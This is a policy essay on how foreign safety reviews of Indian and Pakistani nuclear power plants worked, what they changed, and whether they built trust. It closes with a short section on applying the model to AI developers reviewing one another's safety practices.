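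A U.S. Department of State spokesman said in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (2001) that the shipment violated Russia's non-proliferation commitments because India did not have safeguards on all its facilities.

The safety argument for supplying fuel appears weak, because a reactor that runs out can shut down, and new fuel does not help cool the used fuel. A better argument is that operators who are short of fuel may leave it in the core too long or try a substitute. But if "safe operation" includes continuing to operate, anything a reactor needs is essential to safety, and the exception has hardly any limit. Canada had been much stricter about the fuelling machines at Karachi.

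Pakistan complained that India might use the Russian fuel for military purposes, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Complaints over Russian fuel shipments*. Direct military use was unlikely, because the uranium was only slightly enriched and inspectors were watching the reactors. An indirect benefit is conceivable, because India was developing fuel containing plutonium for reactors of this type, and imported uranium may have saved it from using some of its plutonium at Tarapur. It is unclear whether any of that plutonium would have been available for weapons.

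The dispute resumed in March 2006, when Russia proposed another fuel delivery. India's Ministry of External Affairs said that Russia had approached the NSG under the safety exception and was breaking no rule (*Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs to questions*, 2006). India had first asked the United States for fuel, but American law did not allow the sale.

By then the American objection had changed. A State Department spokesman quoted by Rediff accepted that India needed fuel, but said that supply deals should come only after India took the steps it had promised under its new nuclear agreement with Washington. The Americans were much more worried about losing leverage over India's separation plan than about what would happen to the uranium. Russia went ahead with the delivery.

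### Regulators stop talking

Governments also withheld safety contacts as a punishment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Indian counterpart, AERB, had held talks on reactor safety in the 1990s. Washington suspended them after the May 1998 nuclear tests, and they resumed in early 2003, when the commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, visited India. The tests had not made talks about safety regulation any more useful to bomb designers. The suspension signalled disapproval, but it harmed the organisation responsible for preventing accidents.

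Stackhouse reported that Canada was considering a similar step, removing India from COG, and that at least four Indians connected with the nuclear programme had been refused visas. "I have been under sanctions since 1974", Prasad said. "I survived." He was unimpressed because he could get foreign expertise through WANO.

Canada and India reached an understanding on safety in 2005. In WikiLeaks' *cable 05OTTAWA2909* (2005), a leaked American diplomatic report, a Canadian official described it as India's positive response to a proposal Canada had made 15 years earlier. He insisted that it was "collaboration", not "cooperation", and that the scientific exchanges would stay in the public domain.

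The distinction mattered less for India after 6 September 2008, when the NSG exempted it from the full-scope safeguards condition and suppliers no longer needed to call a sale a safety measure. Canada later signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, under which a Canadian company agreed to supply more than seven million pounds of uranium over five years, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission.

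Pakistan has no such exemption. *Collaboration in Nuclear Science and Technology*, a sympathetic study of Pakistan's regulator by Iftakhar and Raza, lists technology denials and limited access to safety codes and standards among the regulator's difficulties. The NSG's exception allows suppliers to sell Pakistan an essential part for a safeguarded reactor, but does not oblige them to do so, or to share the documents a regulator would use to judge whether the part is good enough.

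## Did the reviews make the plants safer?

Chashma 1 in Pakistan offers the best test of whether outside reviews improve a plant. The IAEA sent an OSART there in January 2004 and another in November 2015, and the main conclusions of both are public. Managers changed several working practices on the reviewers' advice, and some of the plant's problems were less basic by the second visit. But in 2018 reviewers were still criticising how the plant learned from its mistakes, a subject the first team had raised in 2004. The published evidence from Pakistan and India does not settle whether the reviews made an accident less likely.

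### The first review of Chashma

When the 2004 team arrived, the reactor had been supplying electricity for less than four years. The IAEA reviewers found engineers with a strong technical education, a good training centre and a willingness to improve. They mainly criticised the managers, who they said needed to set and enforce high safety standards, spend more time in the plant, and learn to delegate. They also wanted staff to follow procedures more closely, including radiation protection rules.

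In another of its main proposals, the team asked management to make Chashma's operating experience programme effective, having examined it in extra depth. Operating experience is the industry's term for lessons from events at a plant and at others like it. If staff record a valve failure, find out why it happened and check similar valves, they may prevent something worse.

Some of the plant's trouble was beyond its managers' control. The reviewers said Chashma was in difficulty because of its "isolation from the rest of the nuclear industry", and hoped that an IAEA support project would help. The Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2010), a national report to other governments, describes an example of what this isolation could mean. PNRA had made it a licence condition that the plant install a system for detecting loose metal parts in the reactor's coolant,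 where they can damage the fuel. "International procurement constraints", which the reviewers had no power to remove, kept the plant from installing one on time. The plant asked for a waiver, took more care to keep foreign objects out during maintenance, and checked the coolant's radioactivity more often. It installed a system at the next refuelling through Pakistan's own efforts.

In 2004 the managers said they would accept a return visit in about eighteen months. It is unclear whether the IAEA made one. A follow-up review of the plant, due in December 2009, had not taken place by September 2010.

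### Eleven years later

The second team came from Brazil, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, and stayed from 23 November to 10 December 2015. The IAEA again praised the operators' training. The plant's instructors now searched the control room's daily logbooks for events and recreated them on the simulator so that operators could learn from them. The table compares the criticisms over time.

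| Subject | IAEA, 2004 | IAEA, 2015 | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' standards | Set high standards and enforce them | Make expectations clear and correct unsafe behaviour | WANO, 2018: improve the programme for reducing human error |
| Procedures | Write and revise them faster in most areas | Improve how the plant reviews and validates them | WANO, 2018: long-standing operating instructions could contribute to events |
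| Operating experience | Make the programme effective | A finding, though not among the main proposals | IAEA, 2017: insufficient progress |
| Emergency diesel generators | Not a main proposal | Monitor and analyse their reliability better | No later criticism made public |
| Isolation from the industry | A cause of difficulty | Not in the main conclusions | Not mentioned |

The plant's clearest progress was in its procedures. In 2004 it had not finished writing them, but by 2015 the reviewers were concerned about whether they had been properly checked. The criticism of managers hardly changed. Both teams found that managers tolerated poor practice, and addressing this was the first of the main proposals in 2015.

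The diesel generators supply power to the cooling systems if the grid fails. Flooding disabled the generators at Fukushima in 2011, which gave safety reviewers good reason to examine backup generators more closely. Their appearance on the 2015 list therefore does not mean that they had deteriorated since 2004.

The two reviews are an imperfect before-and-after comparison because the teams used different criteria and saw the plant in different conditions. The 2004 team judged the plant against the IAEA's safety standards and "best international practices", while the 2015 team used only the standards, many of which the IAEA had revised by then. According to the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *Seventh National Report for 2017 Review Meeting* (2016), Chashma 1 shut down for refuelling on 11 September 2015 and did not restart until December, because inspectors had found cracks at the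 roots of the turbine blades. The plant was therefore not running for most or all of the 2015 team's visit, so the reviewers could watch maintenance but not much ordinary operation.

### Learning from mistakes

The operating-experience programme shows most clearly what the reviews could and could not do. After the 2004 mission, WANO reviewed Chashma 1 in 2012 and returned in May 2015. PNRA lists the improvements that followed, including an updated operating-experience programme and a new self-assessment system, which it describes as "established and implemented". Six months after WANO's return visit, the second OSART still found a problem with operating experience.

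IAEA reviewers returned to the plant on 11–15 December 2017 to follow up on their findings. The Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority reports that the plant had dealt with, or was dealing with, 97% of the recommendations. The IAEA judged progress insufficient only on operating experience. If the remaining 3% was a single recommendation, the team had made about 30 to 40 in all.

A 97% figure is ordinary for an IAEA follow-up visit, so the one failure is more informative. The plant had written a programme and updated it after WANO's criticism, but the reviewers could see that it still wasn't working properly.

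This time Chashma revised its corrective action programme, a standard system at power stations in which staff report problems and managers rank them, look for causes and track repairs. The plant added missing elements to the programme and set up a group from several departments to screen new reports every day. The committee that approves the causes and remedies also began to meet daily.

Three months later, in March 2018, WANO reviewed selected areas of the same plant and recommended improvements to the corrective action programme, self-assessment and the programme for reducing human error. The new routine may not have had enough time to show results. But the plant had reported two years earlier that its self-assessment system had been implemented, and reviewers were again asking it to improve that system. The plant added categories to its problem reports so that managers could pick out near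 misses or failures of critical equipment, and planned a formal check on the quality of its investigations.

PNRA also lists a daily meeting of managers, chaired by the plant manager, among the responses to WANO's review. It sounds much like the daily meetings that followed the IAEA's visit, so it is hard to tell which review led to it. Still, the plant probably wouldn't have made these changes in 2018 without outside pressure. Eleven years passed between the IAEA's first criticism and its second with no published sign of an effective remedy, and the new routine came after reviewers had returned and refused to pass the old one. For this problem, the return visit seems to have mattered more than the original advice.

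WANO reviewed all four reactors at Chashma together in August and September 2018. It stressed the need to keep equipment in good condition and to control changes to it, so that the plant's actual layout matches the one its engineers and operators rely on. When WANO returned in February 2021, it found satisfactory progress in most of the areas, though PNRA does not name the exceptions.

The reviews were unlikely to catch the fault that caused a fire at Chashma 1 between those two visits. On 5 July 2019 a power connection overheated in a cabinet of circuit breakers that supply electric heaters in the reactor's pressure-control system. Alarms spread to neighbouring rooms, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators attributed the fire to loose connections caused by misaligned connectors, a design fault. An OSART doesn't review design, and a WANO team would have noticed the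 misalignment only by luck. The operators' response is closer to what reviewers examine, and they appear to have controlled the fire without much trouble.

### Karachi 1 near the end of its life

WANO reviewed Karachi 1 from 4 to 21 December 2017, and Pakistan published the main findings. The team praised a new computer system for recording how the reactor behaved during disturbances, better control of radioactive contamination, and new fire protection on the cable trays. The fire protection would help stop one fire from disabling safety systems meant to back each other up.

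Its criticisms were more serious:

- **Procedures.** In a few cases staff had not followed important requirements when they tested the emergency diesel generators. There were also gaps in how they protected equipment during operation and maintenance.
- **Equipment.** On many occasions the plant's processes for planning work, analysing faults and correcting them had failed to resolve long-standing reliability problems or to prevent significant events.
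- **Leadership.** The station's leaders had not set high enough standards or reinforced them.

The team also assessed the plant against ten traits of a good safety culture. It saw the most room for improvement in work processes and rated continuous learning the strongest.

Some of this contradicts earlier, more favourable reports. A WANO mission in 2014 had reported improvements in how Karachi's staff used and followed procedures. PNRA also credited WANO's technical support missions with helping to improve the diesel generators' performance indicators. Those gains may not have lasted, or they may have been real but limited, since a generator can start reliably even when the people testing it skip a step. In either case, the favourable 2014 report was not a reliable guide to how the plant was run in 2017.

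The 2019 edition of Pakistan's national report, the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, is blunter than the 2022 edition. Its finding about leadership includes a sentence that blames low standards for a radiation overdose and several shutdowns, and warns that worse events could follow. The 2022 edition omits this sentence, and readers can't see the omission because the edition underlines new text but doesn't mark deletions. The editors may have just been shortening the text, since they also removed a flattering sentence about the staff's positive attitude and kept a full account of an overexposure in another chapter.

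WANO was probably referring to that overexposure. Four workers received more than the annual legal limit of radiation while testing a valve after maintenance. Pakistan reported it to the IAEA as a level 2 event on a scale that runs to 7. The plant's own investigation found that staff had not followed the procedure adequately and that supervision had been poor, which is close to WANO's diagnosis. The plant revised the procedure, required more supervision and added the lessons to its training.

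In October 2018 a small IAEA team arrived at Karachi 1 to examine how the plant was managing ageing. The reactor had been in commercial operation for 46 years, and its operating approval had expired the day before. The IAEA's *Karachi SALTO Expert Mission executive summary* (SALTO missions concern the safety of long-term operation) describes the staff as open and professional and their inspection programme for the steam generators as good. But it also lists nine issues. For example, the plant had no systematic programme for managing ageing cables, did not plan ahead for equipment becoming obsolete, and had an inadequate programme for proving that safety equipment would work in accident conditions.

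In 2007, the IAEA had sent another team to study ageing at the plant. The 2018 team did not check whether the plant had carried out the earlier team's recommendations. Checking would have given better evidence of the reviews' effect than either visit alone.

The plant stayed shut for about eight months. Engineers assessed the fuel channels, measured pipe thickness, overhauled pumps and valves, and cleaned and tested the steam generators. This sort of work was needed to address WANO's criticism, but PNRA describes it as work to justify running the reactor for longer, and PAEC would have needed to do much of it for the licence anyway. The reactor restarted in May 2019. PAEC asked for permission to run it until 2024 but closed it for good in August 2021, so any improvement could have helped prevent an accident for a little over two years.

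Any outside review of Karachi 2 and 3, the two large reactors that replaced it, is hard to find. WANO reviewed Chashma 3 in January 2016, nine months before its first chain reaction, and planned to review Chashma 4 a year later. Karachi 2 and 3 started commercial operation in May 2021 and April 2022, but PNRA's 2022 account of international reviews includes none at either. WANO may well have held a pre-startup review that nobody announced. The public record of outside reviews is therefore thinnest for the reactors that supply most of Pakistan's nuclear electricity and are nearest its largest city.

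### The leak at Kakrapar

India has published so little of what WANO found that outsiders can only compare the dates of visits with later events. The most serious of these events was at Kakrapar, in Gujarat, where a pressure tube in the first reactor cracked and leaked heavy water on 11 March 2016. The reactor shut down automatically, and NPCIL declared an emergency on the site, which lasted about ten days while engineers found and isolated the leaking channel. Officials reported no release of radioactivity above the permitted limits.

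A channel in the second reactor had leaked in July 2015. Investigators eventually found corrosion on the outside of the pressure tubes in both reactors and attributed it to impurities in the carbon dioxide that fills the gap around each tube. The tubes in the first reactor were only about five years old, because NPCIL had already replaced the original set. The company replaced them all again, and the reactor did not restart until 2019.

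WANO's reviewers had visited Kakrapar twice between 2010 and 2015. The Indian government does not say whether they looked at the gas system or at how staff monitored it for leaks, though a review can cover both chemistry and maintenance. They could not have seen corrosion on tubes inside the reactor core, and nobody at the time had reason to expect it on tubes so new. The station's response in the eight months between the leaks would be a better test of the reviews, because staff who learned well from events would have asked at once whether the other reactor had the same problem. No WANO review from that period is public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had warned the station about how it investigated events.

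WANO had also reviewed the Tarapur station before its trouble with cracks. Reviewers sample a plant's work for two or three weeks, and most equipment failures have causes that they had no chance to see. We therefore can't judge the quality of a review from later trouble, as at these two stations, or from a quiet year.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

It is hard to tell whether the reviews made plants safer because neither country has similar plants that went without them. WANO has reviewed every established power station in both. The closest comparison is between Rajasthan 3 and 4, which the IAEA reviewed, and the Indian reactors of the same design that it did not. But NPCIL sensibly applied the lessons from Rajasthan at the other stations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the IAEA review.

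Many other things were also changing at the plants. After Fukushima, PAEC drew up its own list of improvements for each site. At Karachi 1 it built an eight-foot wall to protect emergency equipment from floods, installed twelve devices to remove hydrogen after an accident, and added a system for pumping water into the plant from outside. Meanwhile the regulator, PNRA, was conducting its periodic review of the reactor. The plant submitted a hundred reports, and PNRA replied with 270 queries. The IAEA also organised more than 45 expert missions and national workshops under a single project with Pakistan, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA helps streamline Pakistan's nuclear power programme*.

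The fire protection at Karachi shows how easily a review can seem to have caused an improvement. WANO listed it as a strength in December 2017, but PNRA had taken the same equipment into account a couple of months earlier, when it agreed to extend the reactor's licence. The plant therefore had a strong reason to install the equipment even without a WANO review.

A high rate of completed recommendations may also overstate a review's effect. In a report on a Lithuanian plant, the IAEA (2022) describes carrying out an OSART's recommendations as "entirely discretionary", so managers may act fastest on advice they already agreed with or had been trying to persuade their head office to pay for. The rate then partly reflects how welcome the advice was. The review may still have helped in such cases by bringing the work forward or getting it funded, but the effect is smaller than the rate suggests.

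Counts of reported events are also hard to interpret. If a plant improves its reporting, as Chashma tried to in 2018, staff will record more near misses, and the plant will look less safe just as it becomes safer. A fall in reported events could mean that maintenance has improved or that employees are more afraid to report problems.

### Clean records and confident operators

Pakistani officials point to the absence of accidents. Dr Anwar, speaking for Pakistan in 2026, said five decades of safe operation showed that the country's safety regime was robust, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors*.

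Pakistan's lack of severe accidents is limited evidence of safety because such accidents are rare. Its reactors have accumulated about 120 reactor-years, counting from the year each one started up. A common safety target for older reactors is no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of no such accident in 120 reactor-years is 0.9999^120, or about 99%. If the reactors were ten times as dangerous, it would still be about 89%. The clean record therefore rules out very dangerous reactors, but it can't distinguish good ones from mediocre ones or show what the reviews contributed.

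M. V. Ramana, the physicist who has accused AERB of a conflict of interest, and Ashwin Kumar have argued that India's nuclear managers are so sure their reactors are safe that they fail to learn from accidents. The 1993 fire at Narora is one of the strongest examples supporting this view. The turbine's makers had warned that blades of that type could fail, but the operator had not yet replaced them when two broke off and started the fire.

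The outside reviews partly support Ramana and Kumar, even though the reviewers were friendlier to the industry. Teams at Rajasthan, Chashma and Karachi all found that the plant did not investigate the causes of its problems thoroughly enough. The reviews also answer part of the criticism, since each operator invited the reviewers. Rajasthan and Chashma, the only plants whose responses are known in any detail, both acted on the finding. Their responses, which included daily meetings about mistakes held on a foreign team's advice, show that the programmes were not completely closed to criticism.

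The governments' later use of the reviews fits the critics' argument better. In its 2010 national report, Pakistan described the safety record of its plants as "quite satisfactory" and said that international peer reviews had substantiated this. By 2016 it was calling the record "excellent", again citing the reviews, and it repeated the word in the 2019 and 2022 editions. In both of those editions, the word appears only a few pages before WANO's finding that the leaders at Karachi had not set high enough standards.

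## Did the reviews build trust abroad or between India and Pakistan?

In India and Pakistan, safety reviews by outsiders gave foreign regulators specific matters to discuss. There is little sign that the reviews made foreign suppliers more willing to sell to either country, eased either government's worries about an accident in the other, or persuaded local opponents to trust the reactors' operators.

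### What suppliers asked for

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from its full-scope safeguards condition in September 2008. At that time India had never hosted an IAEA safety team at a power station. Pakistan had been hosting them since 1985 and received no exemption.

The NSG's statement listed the Indian commitments that its members had taken into account, none of which concerned reactor safety. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civilian ones and sign an additional protocol. It had also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, control its exports, and avoid spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology.

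Strategic interest explains why those promises were enough in India's case. The United States wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. The United States also pressed reluctant members of the group to agree. Safety may still have mattered as a minimum condition, since a serious accident in India would have made the sales harder to defend. But the only foreign teams that had reviewed India's power stations came from WANO, and their findings were confidential.

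India and Pakistan both applied to join the NSG in May 2016. The group decides by consensus and has admitted neither. China has insisted that members first agree on criteria for all countries outside the NPT. By 2016 the IAEA had reviewed a power station and the regulator in each country, so a lack of reviews was not the obstacle. Later that year Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group who now heads the IAEA, drafted possible terms of entry covering matters such as safeguards, the separation of civilian and military facilities, and nuclear testing.

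### Reviews as a diplomatic argument

Pakistan still wants suppliers other than China, and it emphasizes its reviews more than India does. *Pakistan's Robust Nuclear Safety and Security Regime*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the country "a Global Role Model" and cites "rigorous peer reviews" of its regulator, including the IRRS missions. It does not mention the 44 recommendations and suggestions from the first mission.

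In a UN General Assembly debate in autumn 2025, Pakistan asked for fair access to civil nuclear technology and described its power programme as "safe, secure, and fully safeguarded", according to Dawn (2025). Safety reviews support only the claim that the programme is safe. Safeguards inspections support the claim that it is fully safeguarded, at least for the power stations, but no foreign team is known to have checked whether it is secure.

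PAEC's chairman, Raja Ali Raza Anwar, told the IAEA's Board in September 2026 that responsibility for safety and security within a state rests "exclusively and entirely" with that state. According to the Associated Press of Pakistan, he also said that Pakistani experts had joined a security review in China that year. Pakistan thus presents itself as giving and taking advice without accepting any reviewer's authority over it.

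After meeting Pakistan's prime minister in February 2025, Grossi praised the country's "safe and secure peaceful nuclear program" in a post that the IAEA republished. The remark was a courtesy during an official visit, not the finding of a review. China remains the only country selling Pakistan power reactors, and it first agreed to do so more than a decade before an IAEA safety team reviewed Chashma.

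Indian officials have also cited their country's reviews when speaking abroad, as Sinha did in Vienna in 2014. But after 2008 India no longer needed the reviews to argue for trade.

### Questions from other regulators

Foreign regulators made more practical use of the reviews. Before the Convention on Nuclear Safety's 2017 meeting, other governments sent India written questions. Canada quoted the 2015 IRRS mission's finding that AERB lacked dedicated expertise in human and organisational factors, and asked what AERB had done about it. India replied in *Answers to the Questions on Indian National Report for 7th Review Meeting* that it was training a group of existing staff, because people with both the technical and the softer skills were hard to recruit and keep.

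The Netherlands complained that India had promised to act on the mission's advice and had pointed to the report on AERB's website, but had not said what it had done. The Dutch wording suggests that AERB had published the report. The Dutch and the Swiss asked when the follow-up mission would come. India answered that AERB needed time to see how its changes worked, and the mission came five years later.

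Canada, whose reactors use similar tubes, was blunter about the pressure tube leaks at Kakrapar in 2015 and 2016. It wrote that India appeared not to have shared what it had learned with other countries, and proposed that India work on sharing such information faster and more fully. India listed eleven meetings, reports and other contacts and denied that it had a problem. The dates partly support both countries. India told other regulators of CANDU-type reactors about the first leak within five months, but took fifteen months to post a report on the IAEA's system for sharing lessons from incidents.

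These doubts did not interrupt trade, since a Canadian company was already selling India uranium. Sri Lanka, across a narrow sea from Kudankulam, had more reason to worry about an accident than about trade. It asked what safety features the Kudankulam reactors had that older reactors lacked. India answered in part that the station keeps enough cooling water and diesel to manage for seven days without outside help.

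Between 2017 and 2021, AERB signed or renewed cooperation agreements with regulators in Bangladesh, Britain, the United States, Vietnam and France, according to the IAEA's *Country Review Report for India* (2023). None of these agreements was with Pakistan's regulator. The foreign regulators evidently thought AERB was worth working with, though the agreements may have resulted more from good diplomatic relations than from any review.

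### Indian and Pakistani experts in the same room

The IAEA brought experts from eight countries to Rajasthan in 2012, and Pakistan was not one of them. The IAEA team at Chashma in 2004 included no Indian expert, and neither did the IAEA team there in 2015. (The agency does not give the nationalities of its own staff on the teams.)

The lack of an expert from the rival state on all three teams is weak evidence that either country would refuse the other's experts. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and each team drew on seven or eight of them. If the IAEA had picked countries at random, the chance of this happening would have been about 40%. Pakistan's absence from the Rajasthan team is slightly stronger evidence, because Pakistan was one of only seven countries with CANDU-family reactors, and two of the others, Canada and Romania, sent experts.

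NPCIL and PAEC both belong to WANO's Tokyo centre, but no public record shows that WANO has ever brought staff from one company into the other's plants. It may have done so quietly, since it does not publish who serves on its teams. Pakistanis also seem to have been absent from a seminar on heavy-water reactors that the Tokyo centre helped to run in Mumbai in May 2017, when Pakistan's own heavy-water reactor, Karachi 1, was still in service. Smith's *Tokyo Centre sponsors PHWR Operational Performance Improvement Seminar* reports more than 120 participants from seven countries and does not list Pakistan.

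The two countries' regulators do meet. According to the IAEA's *CANDU Regulators' Forum*, the agency set up a group in the mid-1990s for countries that run CANDU-type reactors, and its members meet every year. The IAEA reported that Indian and Pakistani officials met colleagues from five other countries in Vienna for five days in December 2018 to discuss how to decide whether an old reactor may run for longer. Karachi 1 was shut at the time while PAEC made the case for restarting it.

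India reported on the Kakrapar leak at the group's meeting in November 2015. If Pakistan's regulator attended as usual, it heard directly from India about a cracked pressure tube made of the same type of alloy as the tubes at Karachi. India would then have given Pakistan useful safety information without anyone visiting a plant. Pakistan has had less reason to take part since 2021, when Karachi 1, its last operating reactor of this type, closed.

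Pakistan also sent India written questions in 2017. It asked why India had left Rajasthan 1 out of its safety upgrades, and whether AERB used a particular kind of ageing analysis before letting a plant run beyond its design life. India explained that Rajasthan 1 no longer contained fuel or heavy water, and described its ten-yearly plant reviews. A regulator responsible for an ageing Canadian reactor might ask both questions for its own benefit, and neither was an attempt to embarrass India.

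In 2023 India and Pakistan were in the same review group under the Convention. The group noted that India had closed 11 of 13 recommendations and 20 of 21 suggestions from the IRRS mission, accepted its explanation of the Kakrapar leaks, and identified no new "challenges" for it. Pakistan joined the consensus on the group's report, which described AERB as effectively separate from the organisations producing nuclear power. The IAEA's experts had been more critical of AERB's independence. Pakistan's agreement suggests that its officials kept politics out of the meeting, but it is weak evidence that they trusted India's regulator, because groups that work by consensus tend to be polite.

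### The agreements that bind the two governments

The agreement that best protects nuclear sites in both countries involves no visitors. India and Pakistan signed it on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991. Each country promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations and gives the other a list of its own every 1 January, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) explained when announcing the latest exchange. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts that exchange as the 35th in a row.

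The agreement covers much more than the safety reviews do. Rajen (2000), in *A Survey of Nuclear-Related Agreements and Possibilities for Nuclear Cooperation*, quotes its definition of a nuclear facility, which includes research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and any other installation holding nuclear material. Kahuta, Khushab and Dhruva all fit this definition. The protocols to the Geneva Conventions, by contrast, protect nuclear power stations but not enrichment or reprocessing plants.

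Each side states the latitude and longitude of its sites, and neither has to let anyone check the list or inspect the sites. The arrangement works because each government has installations it does not want bombed. It therefore requires very little trust, which probably helps explain why it has lasted. Rajen pointed out that the agreement also gives both countries safe places to store nuclear weapons.

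The other bilateral agreement concerns accidents with the weapons themselves. In Lahore in February 1999, the two foreign secretaries agreed to notify each other immediately of any nuclear accident that could spread fallout or start a nuclear war. The governments turned part of this into a formal agreement on nuclear weapon accidents, which they signed on 21 February 2007. It ran for five years, and they extended it in 2012 and 2017. It is unclear whether they extended it again in 2022.

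Neither agreement grew out of the safety reviews. The first dates from before India admitted any foreign reviewers, and both deal with dangers that reviewers do not examine. Some proposals would connect the two kinds of contact. Rajen suggested that the countries exchange data on what their coastal reactors at Tarapur and Karachi release into the Arabian Sea, and temporarily open sites outside safeguards to safety audits. Aizaz Chaudhry, then Pakistan's foreign secretary, suggested that the two sides share good practice in nuclear safety, according to The News' *Cooperation with India on nuclear safety, security possible, says foreign secretary*. No such bilateral programme has followed.

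### The radiation rumour of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025. Social media posts then alleged that Indian aircraft had hit the Kirana Hills in Punjab, where Pakistan reportedly keeps nuclear missiles, and that radiation had escaped. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, India's director general of air operations, denied that India had struck the hills and said he had not known of any nuclear installation there. He may well have been joking, but if he was serious, Pakistan had not included the hills in the list of nuclear installations it gave India that January.

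On 13 May an X user posted what looked like an official Pakistani memo confirming a leak in the north of the country. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found spelling mistakes and inconsistencies that strongly suggested a forgery. The memo claimed that Pakistan had informed the IAEA, but the agency had made no such announcement. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, also judged the memo fake and reported that several verified accounts and the website OpIndia had spread it.

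An IAEA spokesperson said on 15 May that, based on the information available to the agency, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked or released radiation, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025). The Wire reports that the spokesperson was replying to an Indian newspaper, and the agency gave a similar reply to the BBC's Urdu service. In the replies that the press quoted, the agency did not say what its information was.

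The IAEA was much more forthcoming a month later, when it published a numbered series of updates after attacks damaged nuclear facilities in Iran. In *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025), Grossi cited a 48-nation monitoring network that would have detected an important release from a damaged power reactor. Such a network is less useful for a place like the Kirana Hills, because a bomb that broke open a weapon or a store of plutonium would contaminate a small area and might not register on instruments in neighbouring countries. The agency's inspectors also have no access to Pakistan's military sites. Its denial is therefore stronger evidence about the power stations than about the hills, although nobody has produced a radiation reading to support the rumour.

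No public evidence suggests that the safety reviews or the bilateral agreements helped settle the matter. A duty to report accidents does little to counter a false rumour, because a government that has had no accident has nothing to report. The IAEA's short answer did more, and newspapers in both countries carried it. The agency's safety missions may have contributed to its credibility, but its inspectors and its role as the centre for accident reports are more obvious reasons to believe it.

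The Express Tribune's *IAEA refutes Indian media reports of radiation leak in Pakistan* (2025) reported that the two governments were accusing each other of mismanaging nuclear weapons. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, called for the IAEA to supervise Pakistan's arsenal, and Pakistan's foreign ministry replied by pointing to thefts of radioactive material in India. Forty years of visits to Pakistan's power stations were irrelevant to this dispute because no reviewer had examined how either country guards its weapons.

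Routine contact between India and Pakistan continued in 2026. The governments exchanged their lists of nuclear installations on 1 January although relations were in "deep freeze", according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). In April, India sent 15 delegates, including experts from NPCIL and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's meeting in Vienna. A Pakistani chaired the meeting, and AERB's chairman led the Indian delegation, according to AERB's *India Participates in the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). Rajen argued in 2000 that nuclear cooperation involving other countries could continue through a crisis, while purely bilateral projects might stall. The list exchange is bilateral and still continued, but it requires much less cooperation than the projects he had in mind.

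### People near the plants

Little is known about what local people thought of the published reviews. No opinion survey from Rajasthan or Chashma appears to compare views before and after a mission. The remaining evidence is the behaviour of organised opponents, who may not represent their neighbours.

Protests at Kudankulam continued after the IAEA's favourable announcement about Rajasthan in November 2012. Opponents also continued a case in India's Supreme Court, which in May 2013 allowed the plant to start. They had no particular reason to be reassured by the review, because it covered two reactors of a different design at the other end of the country.

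Karachi citizens went to court in 2014 over the lack of a public hearing on two large Chinese reactors planned for the city, and the Sindh High Court temporarily halted construction. Two years later, the physicists A. H. Nayyar and Zia Mian criticised the decision to license the reactors. The regulator replied in Dawn's *PNRA response* (2016) that its regulations followed IAEA standards and drew on American and Chinese ones, and that the operator had to submit a safety analysis.

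The critics in both countries mainly objected to a reactor's site and design. An OSART assesses neither, so even people who fully believed its report could reasonably have kept objecting.

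## Could AI developers open their safety practice and keep capabilities secret?

India and Pakistan let foreign engineers criticise how they maintained their reactors, but kept their weapons plutonium and uranium out of sight. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also have secrets, including their training methods, the military uses of their models, and the models' weights (the billions of numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model). The proposal is that rival companies or states keep these secret but invite outsiders, including one another's experts, to review how they prevent accidents. Reviewers could check, for example, how quickly an engineer who sees a model misbehaving can get it switched off, which would not reveal any of the secrets.

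### Where the idea comes from

Part of the proposal came from a workshop held by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to avoid misreading each other, such as setting up hotlines or inviting observers to military exercises. One suggestion was that states share their procedures for making sure AI systems are safe, instead of information about the systems themselves. A state that wanted to reveal even less could name the people who must approve a worrying capability, or just define which capabilities need extra approval.

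Shoker and colleagues thought this was feasible because performance and safety are separate lines of research. For example, they treat a model's ability to explain nuclear physics as a capability and its refusal to give details of bomb-building as a safety measure. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, are more cautious because some safety techniques also improve performance. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model both better behaved and more useful by training it to give the kind of answers people rate highly.

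Bucknall and colleagues examined four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. They judged cooperation easier on written protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, and on ways to verify claims about AI systems. They saw more risk in sharing computing infrastructure and methods for testing models, but did not rule out either.

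Neither group proposed sending a team to spend weeks with a rival's staff. Some workshop participants did mention an "IAEA for AI", by which they meant an institution that would oversee compliance. That is closer to the work of the IAEA's safeguards inspectors than to its safety reviews. Shoker and colleagues call the analogy potentially problematic.

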